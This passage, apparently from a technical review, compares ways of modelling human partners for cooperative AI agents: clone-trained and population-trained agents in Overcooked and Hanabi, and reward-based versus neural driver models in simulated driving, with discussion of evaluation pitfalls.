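The agents' play fits this explanation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one, whereas the clone-trained agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually played as if everyone would walk round in one direction, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent stuck to the shorter route when carrying a dish to a finished soup, but tended to follow the person's direction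 when carrying onions.

The agent trained with a clone had a smaller lead over the self-play agents when paired with people than when paired with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people learn an agent's habits and work around them, which helps the self-play agents most. The clone cannot learn, so an agent that trains with it cannot discover the benefits of being predictable.

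Suppose a route saves the agent 2 steps per trip if the partner keeps clear, but adds 3 if they collide. With a clone that never keeps clear, the route adds 60 steps over 20 trips, so the agent will avoid it. The same 20 trips would save 17 × 2 − 3 × 3 = 25 steps if the partner were a person who learns to keep clear after three collisions.

### Practice with people or practice with variety

The clone might help because it acts more randomly than a self-play partner, not because it resembles a person. An agent that trains with it meets a wider range of situations, which may make the agent more robust. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it unlikely, because population-based training should also make an agent more robust yet didn't help, and because planners, which can handle any state, showed broadly the same pattern.

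The results with the planners show more clearly that accurate predictions of a partner can help. The coupled planner replans from every state, so it cannot suffer from a lack of practice, and correcting its model of the partner was enough to improve its score. However, this does not show how much of the clone-trained agent's gain came from accurate predictions. The population-based agents provide little evidence either way, because a group of only three agents that train together may all end up playing alike.

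Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested the idea directly with a method they call fictitious co-play. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents separately, each from a different random start, and save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent as the best response to the whole pool.

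The separate starts produce different habits. For example, some pairs learn to pass each other on the left in a corridor, and others on the right. The saved versions add differences in skill without extra training. The new agent has a memory, and it has to adapt to its partners because they are frozen. An agent that trains with a single clone has little reason to learn to adapt, because it meets only one fixed policy and never has to tell partners apart.

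In games of 540 steps, the number of soups delivered depended heavily on the less skilled partners in the pool:

| Training pool | With the proxy human | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained partners only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| All three versions, varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained partners only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

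Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including a clone-trained one (p < .001). People also preferred it to the clone-trained agent, though this result was only just significant (p = .047). The clone-trained agent again beat self-play, but it delivered about as many soups as agents from a group of 32 that had trained together without human data. This suggests that the group of three failed in 2019 because it was too small.

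These findings support the explanation based on variety, since the best agent was trained without any human games. But the clone in this study was trained on less data. Strouse and colleagues had five human games per kitchen to divide between the clone and the proxy human, whereas Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17.

Training with varied partners also helped most when some of them were unskilled. An agent trained alongside thirty-two skilled partners with different habits scored poorly with the proxy human, and adding untrained and half-trained versions of those partners more than doubled the score. People in the study seldom moved, and a fully trained self-play agent hardly ever encounters that behaviour in training. Untrained and half-trained partners do show it, so the pool may have worked partly because some of its members behaved like people.

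### Partners who want something else

Every trained agent in the pool learned from the task's reward, so the agents differ in habits and skills but not in preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen in which tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Self-play agents there all learn to make onion soup, whatever their random start. The fictitious co-play agent then spoils the soup of a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. A clone fitted to such people would at least collect tomatoes. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that fictitious co-play, their method, may produce poor partners when the task's reward does not match how people approach the task.

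Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches again with 80 people, using Counter Circuit and a new version of it with both onions and tomatoes, where one wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. Their own method, GAMMA, trains one network to summarise a player's style in a recorded game as 16 numbers, and a second to predict the player's actions from those numbers and the game so far. Drawing new numbers for each training game creates a new partner, so the agent practises with many styles instead of their average.

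| Agent | Data behind its training partners | Counter Circuit | New kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | Self-play agents | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Maximum-entropy population | Self-play agents chosen for variety | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Clone-trained agent | Human games | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, human | Human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA, simulated | The maximum-entropy population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
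| GAMMA, combined | The same population and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The clone-trained agent scored more than twice as much as fictitious co-play in both kitchens, the reverse of the 2021 result. Liang and colleagues built the pool from 8 self-play agents instead of 32, but the smaller pool is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Strouse and colleagues varied their pool size, 8 agents led to 9.1 deliveries with the proxy human and 32 led to 10.6. Fictitious co-play may also work poorly in these two kitchens because they allow more strategies than the others.

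In Counter Circuit, training with the varied simulated partners of the maximum-entropy population alone produced a better agent than training with the clone. In the new kitchen, where a helper has to know which soup the partner is making, the clone-trained agent did better than agents trained with any of the simulated populations. The combined version of GAMMA scored highest in both kitchens, but its lead over the clone-trained agent in the new kitchen was not significant (p = .43).

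The human players also changed during the study. About half described themselves as new to *Overcooked*, and scores rose over the rounds. Liang and colleagues randomised the order of the agents, so the rise should not have favoured any of them, but no agent had trained with partners who improve from one game to the next.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) asks more directly whether an agent trained with varied simulated partners succeeds by finding a human-like way of playing or by covering more situations. Its method, CoMeDi, looks for partners whose conventions do not work with each other. When paired with people, the resulting agent scored higher than an expert human partner did (p = .045). People followed several conventions, and the one found by ordinary self-play worked well in only half of the convention-specific situations. The study concludes that both explanations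 are right, because the agent had found several human-like conventions and could also cope with departures from them.

But this depends on the search finding the conventions people use. In Liang and colleagues' new kitchen, CoMeDi never learned to use tomatoes and scored only 27.1.

More recent studies have improved both the simulated partners and how agents adapt to them. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent that works out its partner's strategy during play scored significantly higher than GAMMA and than a best response to a population, in a study with 119 participants. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), an agent trained with a range of suboptimal partners and no human data also worked well with 40 people, and collided with them less often. The 2025 comparison did not include an agent trained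 with a single clone, so it does not show whether the newer methods make human recordings unnecessary.

### Hanabi, where the partner's signals matter

In a kitchen, an agent can see everything its partner sees, and a misunderstanding usually wastes a few steps. In Hanabi, by contrast, players see each other's cards but not their own, and depend on a limited supply of hints to know what to play. A perfect game scores 25, but a team that makes three mistakes scores zero, so a team can lose the whole game by misreading hints.

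Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, made the game a public test of how well agents play with human-like partners. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community whose members share a documented set of conventions. They released only 3,079 of them (1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player) because human data is scarce in most applications. The models that stand in for human players stay on a server, and each entrant gets one run of 1,000 games per setting, to prevent entrants from tuning their agents to the test.

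Plain clones were too fragile to serve as proxy humans, even with all the data. When they played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and in 66% to 76% of three-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training them by self-play, while penalising departures from the clone's action probabilities. The training minimises

(1 − λ) · self-play loss + λ · divergence from the clone

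with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. When they set λ to zero, the agents drifted away from human conventions and played badly with the proxies.

With the penalty, the share of zero scores fell below 0.5%. The proxies predicted 63% of people's moves in two-player games and 44% in three-player games, compared with 67% and 51% for the clones. They gave hints about as often as people do and had about as much information about the cards they played. They also have a memory of the game so far, so unlike the proxy human in the kitchen, they can respond to a partner who plays unexpectedly.

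These were the average scores in 2025:

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Clone with further self-play | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
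| Best response to a clone | All games | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Proxy humans with each other | All games | 22.8 | 20.9 |

Predicting a partner well and playing well with one are different skills. In two-player games, the clone had the lowest log loss of any agent limited to the released games (0.86), but it was the worst teammate, with a median score of zero. The best response to the same kind of clone predicted people very poorly, with a log loss of 10.82, yet it scored 19.4 with the proxies. It scored this well even though the clone's top prediction was right only 46% of the time.

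The best response scored much higher when its clone was trained on more data, especially with three players. But the clone trained on the full data learned from the same collection of games as the proxies, so these scores probably overstate how well such an agent would do with new people.

With two players, fictitious co-play did much worse than the clone-trained agent, even though it trained with a pool of 144 partners. A likely reason is that each self-play agent develops its own code for hints, and practice with 36 such codes does little to help an agent read a new one. The human games used to train the clone contain the code that the human players use. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one fictitious co-play agent because training takes so much compute, so its exact score is uncertain. With three players, the two methods scored almost the same.

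The two-player score of off-belief learning shows that an agent can also succeed without learning people's conventions. The method avoids private codes by training an agent to rely on what a hint literally reveals about the cards, with no assumptions about its partner's conventions. It scored higher than every method that used the few thousand released games, but lower than a best response to a clone fitted to over 100,000 games.

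Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a general language model from early 2025, without training it on Hanabi. With two players it scored 5.4, or 9.9 when its instructions described the conventions. With three players and the same description it scored 14.6, more than any method restricted to the released games. It played only 100 games per test, and its scores are little evidence of what later language models can do.

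All of these scores come from games with proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet run a study in which people play with the proxies, which they describe as the ultimate check on whether the proxies behave like human partners.

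## Direct comparisons of reward-based and black-box models

Agents trained with clones of people did better than agents trained by self-play in *Overcooked* and Hanabi, but none of those agents modelled their partner by inferring a reward. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), compared the two approaches directly in a simulated driving task. One robot car predicted the other driver's actions by inferring a reward. Another used a black-box model, a neural network fitted to the driver's actions with no theory of why the driver chose them.

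### Getting past a driver who may make room

The robot car starts behind the driver's car in the same lane. Its reward resembles the driver's but puts ten times as much weight on moving forward. Staying behind earns little reward, and leaving the lane to overtake incurs a penalty. The best plan is to edge off the lane's centre so that the driver moves over. To find this plan, the robot has to predict how the driver will respond to its own movements.

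The driver is a program that, at every step, plans five steps ahead to maximise a weighted sum of features: distance to the robot's car, distance to the lane edges, forward progress, gentle control and staying on the road. It also receives the robot's plan in advance. Choudhury and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, since a real driver would have to know the robot's plan without being told.

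They compared four ways for the robot to learn:

| Method | What the robot learns | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based model | The weights of the driver's features, by IRL | Recordings of the driver near another car |
| Network, recorded data | A prediction of the driver's actions | The same recordings |
| Network, interactive data | A prediction of the driver's actions | Drives with the robot, which uses the latest version of the network |
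| No partner model | The robot's own policy, by reinforcement learning | Drives with the robot |

In the first three methods, the robot tries out plans against the predicted response, takes the first action of the best plan, and plans again. The network is a form of behaviour cloning whose inputs include both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Choudhury and colleagues trained each partner model 30 times on each amount of data, and measured the robot's reward from 25 starting positions.

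The reward-based model needed the least data and earned the most reward. The network trained on interactive data earned almost as much but needed about 100 times as many samples. The robot using the network changed lanes, whereas the robot using the reward-based model only nudged the driver aside. Learning without a partner model took several orders of magnitude more data than the network did and still earned less reward.

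With recorded data alone, the network never learned to pass. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the robot's plans led to situations missing from the recordings, the same distribution shift that makes a behaviour clone's errors compound. The reward-based model learned from the same recordings, but it could predict what a driver with the preferences it had inferred would do in a new situation. If this holds for real drivers, recordings of people driving among other people may be enough to fit a reward, whereas a network may need data from drives with a robot that still drives badly.

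A black-box model doesn't always need interactive data, since the clones in *Overcooked* helped agents without any. Choudhury and colleagues note that their result may depend on how closely the recordings match the robot's later behaviour.

The reward-based model also started with the right features and the right choice rule, so it only had to find a few weights, while the network had to learn everything about the driver from examples. The reward-based model's result is therefore close to the best that IRL could achieve in this task.

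### Drivers who break the assumptions

Choudhury and colleagues then changed the driver in seven ways without telling the reward-based model. They compared this model with the network trained on interactive data:

| Driver | What changes | Better model with plenty of data |
|---|---|---|
| Partly blind | Sees other cars only within a double cone of 45° | Reward-based |
| Protective of blind spots | Dislikes having a car there | Reward-based |
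| Evasive | Leaves a lane as soon as the robot angles towards it | Reward-based |
| Limited control | Can accelerate and turn only half as hard | Reward-based |
| Sensitive at the sides | Minds a car alongside more than one behind | Network, after 900 samples |
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Network, after 500 samples |
| Panicking | Has limited control, and stops dead if a car comes within two lengths behind | Network |

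The first three rows are weak evidence of how well IRL copes with wrong assumptions, because the model was wrong about these drivers mostly in situations that did not arise. A robot that passes from behind is hardly ever in the driver's blind spot, and the evasive driver's habit was never triggered because both cars started in the same lane.

The short-sighted driver is a better test. After about 250 samples, the robot with the reward-based model had learned to change lanes and drive past, while the robot with the network still hit the other car. From 500 samples on, the network did better. By 2,500 samples, its robot had learned to stay in the lane and force the driver out. The reward-based model had not improved, because no choice of weights could make a model that plans five steps ahead behave like a driver who plans one.

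With the panicking driver, the reward-based model did much worse than the network, even with the most data. The robot using the reward-based model barely got past the stationary car, while the robot using the network changed lanes and passed at full speed.

Choudhury and colleagues attribute these results to the trade-off between bias and variance. For example, suppose the squared error of the predictions after n samples is 2 + 100/n for the reward-based model and 1,100/n for the network. The 2 comes from wrong assumptions, so more data cannot reduce it. With 100 samples, the reward-based model has an error of 3 and the network 11. The errors are equal at 500 samples, and at 2,500 the reward-based model's is 2.04 and the network's is 0.44. If the wrong assumptions contributed only 0.2, the network would need 5,000 samples to match the reward-based model. A designer who knows neither the size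 of this bias nor how much data a partner will provide can't say in advance which model will predict better.

In a further test, the robot interacted with the changed drivers using models fitted to the original driver. The reward-based model did better with all of them, including those for whom a refitted network would have worked much better. Choudhury and colleagues attribute this to the network's flexibility, which makes it more sensitive to a change in the data. But the reward-based model had also learned the original driver better, and it would have kept that advantage with drivers who behave almost the same as the original in this task.

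All of these results come from simulated people in one task, with one kind of reward-based model. Choudhury and colleagues designed the deviations themselves and warn that real drivers may deviate in other ways. For example, none of the seven drivers learns how the robot behaves, and most of them still maximise some reward.

A similar reward-based model did worse with real drivers. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt a driver model by Sadigh and co-workers, whose earlier work was also the basis for the model in the passing task. They fitted its reward weights to individual drivers on real motorways. The model chose the right manoeuvre in only 40% of its predictions, and it did not carry out manoeuvres the way people do. The study did not test a clone on the same data, so a clone might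 have done no better.

### Resemblance to people and the training of robots

The reward in the driving task measured how well a robot plans with a partner model. A designer can also use the model as a partner for training the robot, as Carroll and colleagues did with their clone. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested whether the models that most resemble people also train the best robots. None of their models has a reward inferred by IRL, so the study cannot show whether IRL or cloning is better, but it affects how a designer should choose between any two partner models.

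One of the two tasks Jiang and colleagues used was motorway driving, with eight models of the surrounding drivers. Three models combine a car-following formula (by Gipps, by Krauß, or the "intelligent driver model") with a lane-changing rule that weighs the driver's own gain in acceleration against the disadvantage to others. Jiang and colleagues fitted parts of the formulas to drone recordings of German motorways. Three more models are neural networks trained on the same recordings. The first is a plain behaviour clone that outputs a single action, the second assigns probabilities to several possible actions, and the third uses attention, which picks out the relevant parts of the recent past. The last two models accelerate and steer at random.

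Jiang and colleagues let each model drive on a simulated stretch of motorway and compared the result with the recordings:

| Driver model | Crashed | Left the road | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |
| Intelligent driver | 0.06% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Plain clone | 63% | 75% | 0.03 |
| Clone with several actions | 49% | 41% | 0.10 |
| Clone with attention | 45% | 5% | 0.15 |
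| Random | 91% | 52% | 0.05 |
| Random, with wider swerves | 98% | 87% | 0.06 |

The last column is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence for speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and speed relative to that car. Lower values mean a closer resemblance, so by this measure people drive more like the random models than like any of the three formulas. The measure treats each feature separately and pools all moments of all drives, so it reflects how often cars brake, for instance, but not whether they brake when the gap is closing.

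Some of the divergences also look too low. Three quarters of the random drivers' speeds were below 28.8 metres per second, compared with fewer than half of the people's. This difference alone implies a divergence of at least 0.14 for speed, but Jiang and colleagues report 0.03. A different measure, based on how many simulated drives fall close to real ones, also ranked the wildly swerving driver first in one of its versions, so the problem with measuring resemblance goes beyond this one calculation.

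In the second task, a simulated robot hand has to reach a human giver's hand to receive an object. It earns 10 points for every metre closer it gets and 10 more on arrival. Jiang and colleagues built six models of the giver from recordings of pairs of people passing a baton. Three of the models do not respond to the robot. One moves the giver's hand in a straight line as smoothly as possible, one moves it along part of an ellipse, and one reproduces the shapes of recorded movements with a mathematical spring (a "dynamic movement primitive"). The other three are clones that respond to the robot's hand.

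Jiang and colleagues trained a robot with each model, three times over. They then tested every robot with all the models of that task, refitted to separate recordings, and averaged its rewards. To score a measure of resemblance, they looked at which model it ranks as most human-like and calculated

regret = (best robot's average reward − reward of the robot trained with that model) / (best − worst)

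A regret of 0 means that the measure picked the model that trained the best robot, and 1 means that it picked the one that trained the worst. These are some of the results:

| Measure of resemblance | Regret in driving | Regret in handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance (compares averages and spread) | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density (how closely simulated movements cluster around real ones) | 0.01 or 0.85 | 0.07 |
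| Coverage (share of real movements with a simulated one nearby) | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Divergence in speed | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Divergence in acceleration | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Average divergence over all features | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first three measures used a few summary numbers for each movement (its principal components), and the ranges come from varying the number of components. When a neural network produced the summary instead, changing only the network's size moved the regret of the Fréchet distance in driving from 0 to 0.85.

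Choosing the human model with the lowest average divergence gave the best robot in driving and the worst in handover. In driving, that model was the plain clone, which was the best training partner despite crashing 63% of the time. In handover, it was the movement primitives, whereas the best robot had trained with a clone whose average divergence was the second highest of the six. The movement primitives ignore the robot, but this can't fully explain their failure, because the model that moves along an ellipse ignores it too and had a regret of only 0.07.

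Training with the same type of model used in the test did not guarantee the best result either. Robots trained with the intelligent driver model earned an average of 26.9 when they were tested with a separately fitted version of it. Robots trained with either of the other two formulas, or with any of the clones, earned more in the same test.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that training with difficult partners makes a robot more robust. Robots trained among the clones coped well with the orderly, formula-based drivers, but robots trained among the orderly drivers did worse among the clones. Difficulty alone isn't enough, since the random drivers crashed the most and robots trained among them performed poorly.

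But the test favours this kind of practice. Clones and random drivers make up five of the eight test partners, and if the refitted versions crash about as often as the originals, much of a robot's average score comes from avoiding cars that behave as people rarely do. Suppose one robot scores 28 among orderly drivers and 10 among erratic ones, while another scores 25 and 20. With three orderly and five erratic test partners, the second robot wins by 21.9 to 16.8. On a road where 95% of drivers are orderly, the first would win by 27.1 to 24.8. Jiang and colleagues did not test their robots with people, so their results show that resemblance is an unreliable guide, but not which robot would drive best in traffic.

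### Predicting recorded actions

The easiest way to test a partner model is to have it predict recordings it was not trained on, which exposes a model that has only memorised its data. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the predictions of one version of a reward-based driver model differed from the human trajectories by an average of 1.71 metres in training and 2.20 metres in testing.

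Siebinga and colleagues warn that such a distance can be small even when the model makes a serious mistake. Suppose a person overtakes a lorry with half a metre to spare. A model that puts the car 60 centimetres closer to the lorry has predicted a crash. A model that puts the car two metres further back in its lane has more than three times the error but predicts nothing unusual. Siebinga and colleagues therefore first check whether the model produces the right manoeuvre, and only then measure how it carries it out, for instance by the gaps it leaves or the time it takes to change lanes.

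Accuracy also counts every step equally, but the agent may need a prediction only occasionally. If a robot needs predictions only on the 2% of steps when it is deciding whether to pull out, a model that is wrong on exactly those steps and right on all others is 98% accurate but useless to the robot. The robot would be much better off with a model that is right on those steps and on 90% of the others, even though that model is only 90.2% accurate.

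Designers can also test reward-based models in simulation, where the true reward is known. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviewed the measures that human-robot interaction researchers use for these tests. Most fall into two classes, and a worst-case analysis and several examples showed that both can fail to reveal how good the robot's learned behaviour is.

### Running the model forward

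Single-step predictions also show little about how a clone's errors will compound. Under the formula that Jiang and colleagues give for their plain clone's test loss, always predicting the average action would give a loss of about 2. The clone's loss was 0.62, which is clearly better, but it crashed 63% of the time. At its average speed, a car spends about 400 simulation frames on the 420-metre road. A one-in-400 chance of crashing in each frame is enough to produce that crash rate, and a fault that rare barely affects a loss averaged over single steps.

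Running the model forward reveals such faults, but a model can pass this test and still be useless as a partner. A program that replays recordings of people would score perfectly on every measure of resemblance but would never respond to the robot, so a robot trained with it would learn that nobody ever brakes or makes room. To catch this, a designer has to change what the robot does and compare the model's response with a person's, which requires recordings of people responding to different behaviour.

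A model that fails the test is not necessarily a bad training partner, as the crashing clone showed. The same fault is more serious for an agent that uses the model to plan, because the agent would expect ordinary drivers to swerve off the road and might keep unnecessarily far from them.

### Scoring the agent

An agent's score with its own partner model is a poor measure of the model's accuracy. A partner who always gives way makes any agent look good, and the agent may exploit the model's mistakes. Testing with separately fitted partners, such as those in the motorway test, makes such exploitation harder, but the ranking then depends on which partners the designer includes. Like the proxy human in *Overcooked*, these partners may also share the model's mistakes.

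Scoring the robot in trials with people avoids these problems, but the score measures the whole system, including the planner and the people's own efforts to adapt. An error in the model can offset the planner's short horizon. Suppose a robot plans five steps ahead, and a driver makes room four steps after the robot edges out. The robot needs three more steps to get past, so the benefit comes at step seven. With an accurate model, the plan includes the penalty for leaving the centre of the lane but not the benefit, so the robot stays where it is. With a model that wrongly predicts that the driver will make room after one step, the benefit comes at step four, so the robot edges out and gets past. The wrong model therefore gets the higher score. If an engineer later extends the horizon to ten steps, the robot will find the same manoeuvre with the accurate model, but with the wrong one it may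 begin manoeuvres that the driver reacts to too late.

The test setting can also affect how people drive. In several studies of robot cars, people controlled a car shown from above on a screen. Siebinga and colleagues point out that these players feel no danger or motion and don't see other cars loom up in front of them, so they may respond differently in traffic. A realistic driving simulator is better but expensive, and people can behave differently there too. Testing an unproven controller on a real road can be dangerous even under strict supervision.

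Siebinga and colleagues recommend comparing a driver model with recordings of real traffic before anyone puts it in a vehicle, preferably recordings made by drones or cameras without the drivers' knowledge. They accept that a model can be good enough despite clear differences from people, if the designer works out how large an error the controller can handle safely. Even then, they want designers to report how far the model departs from human behaviour, because somebody else may use it in a controller that tolerates less error.
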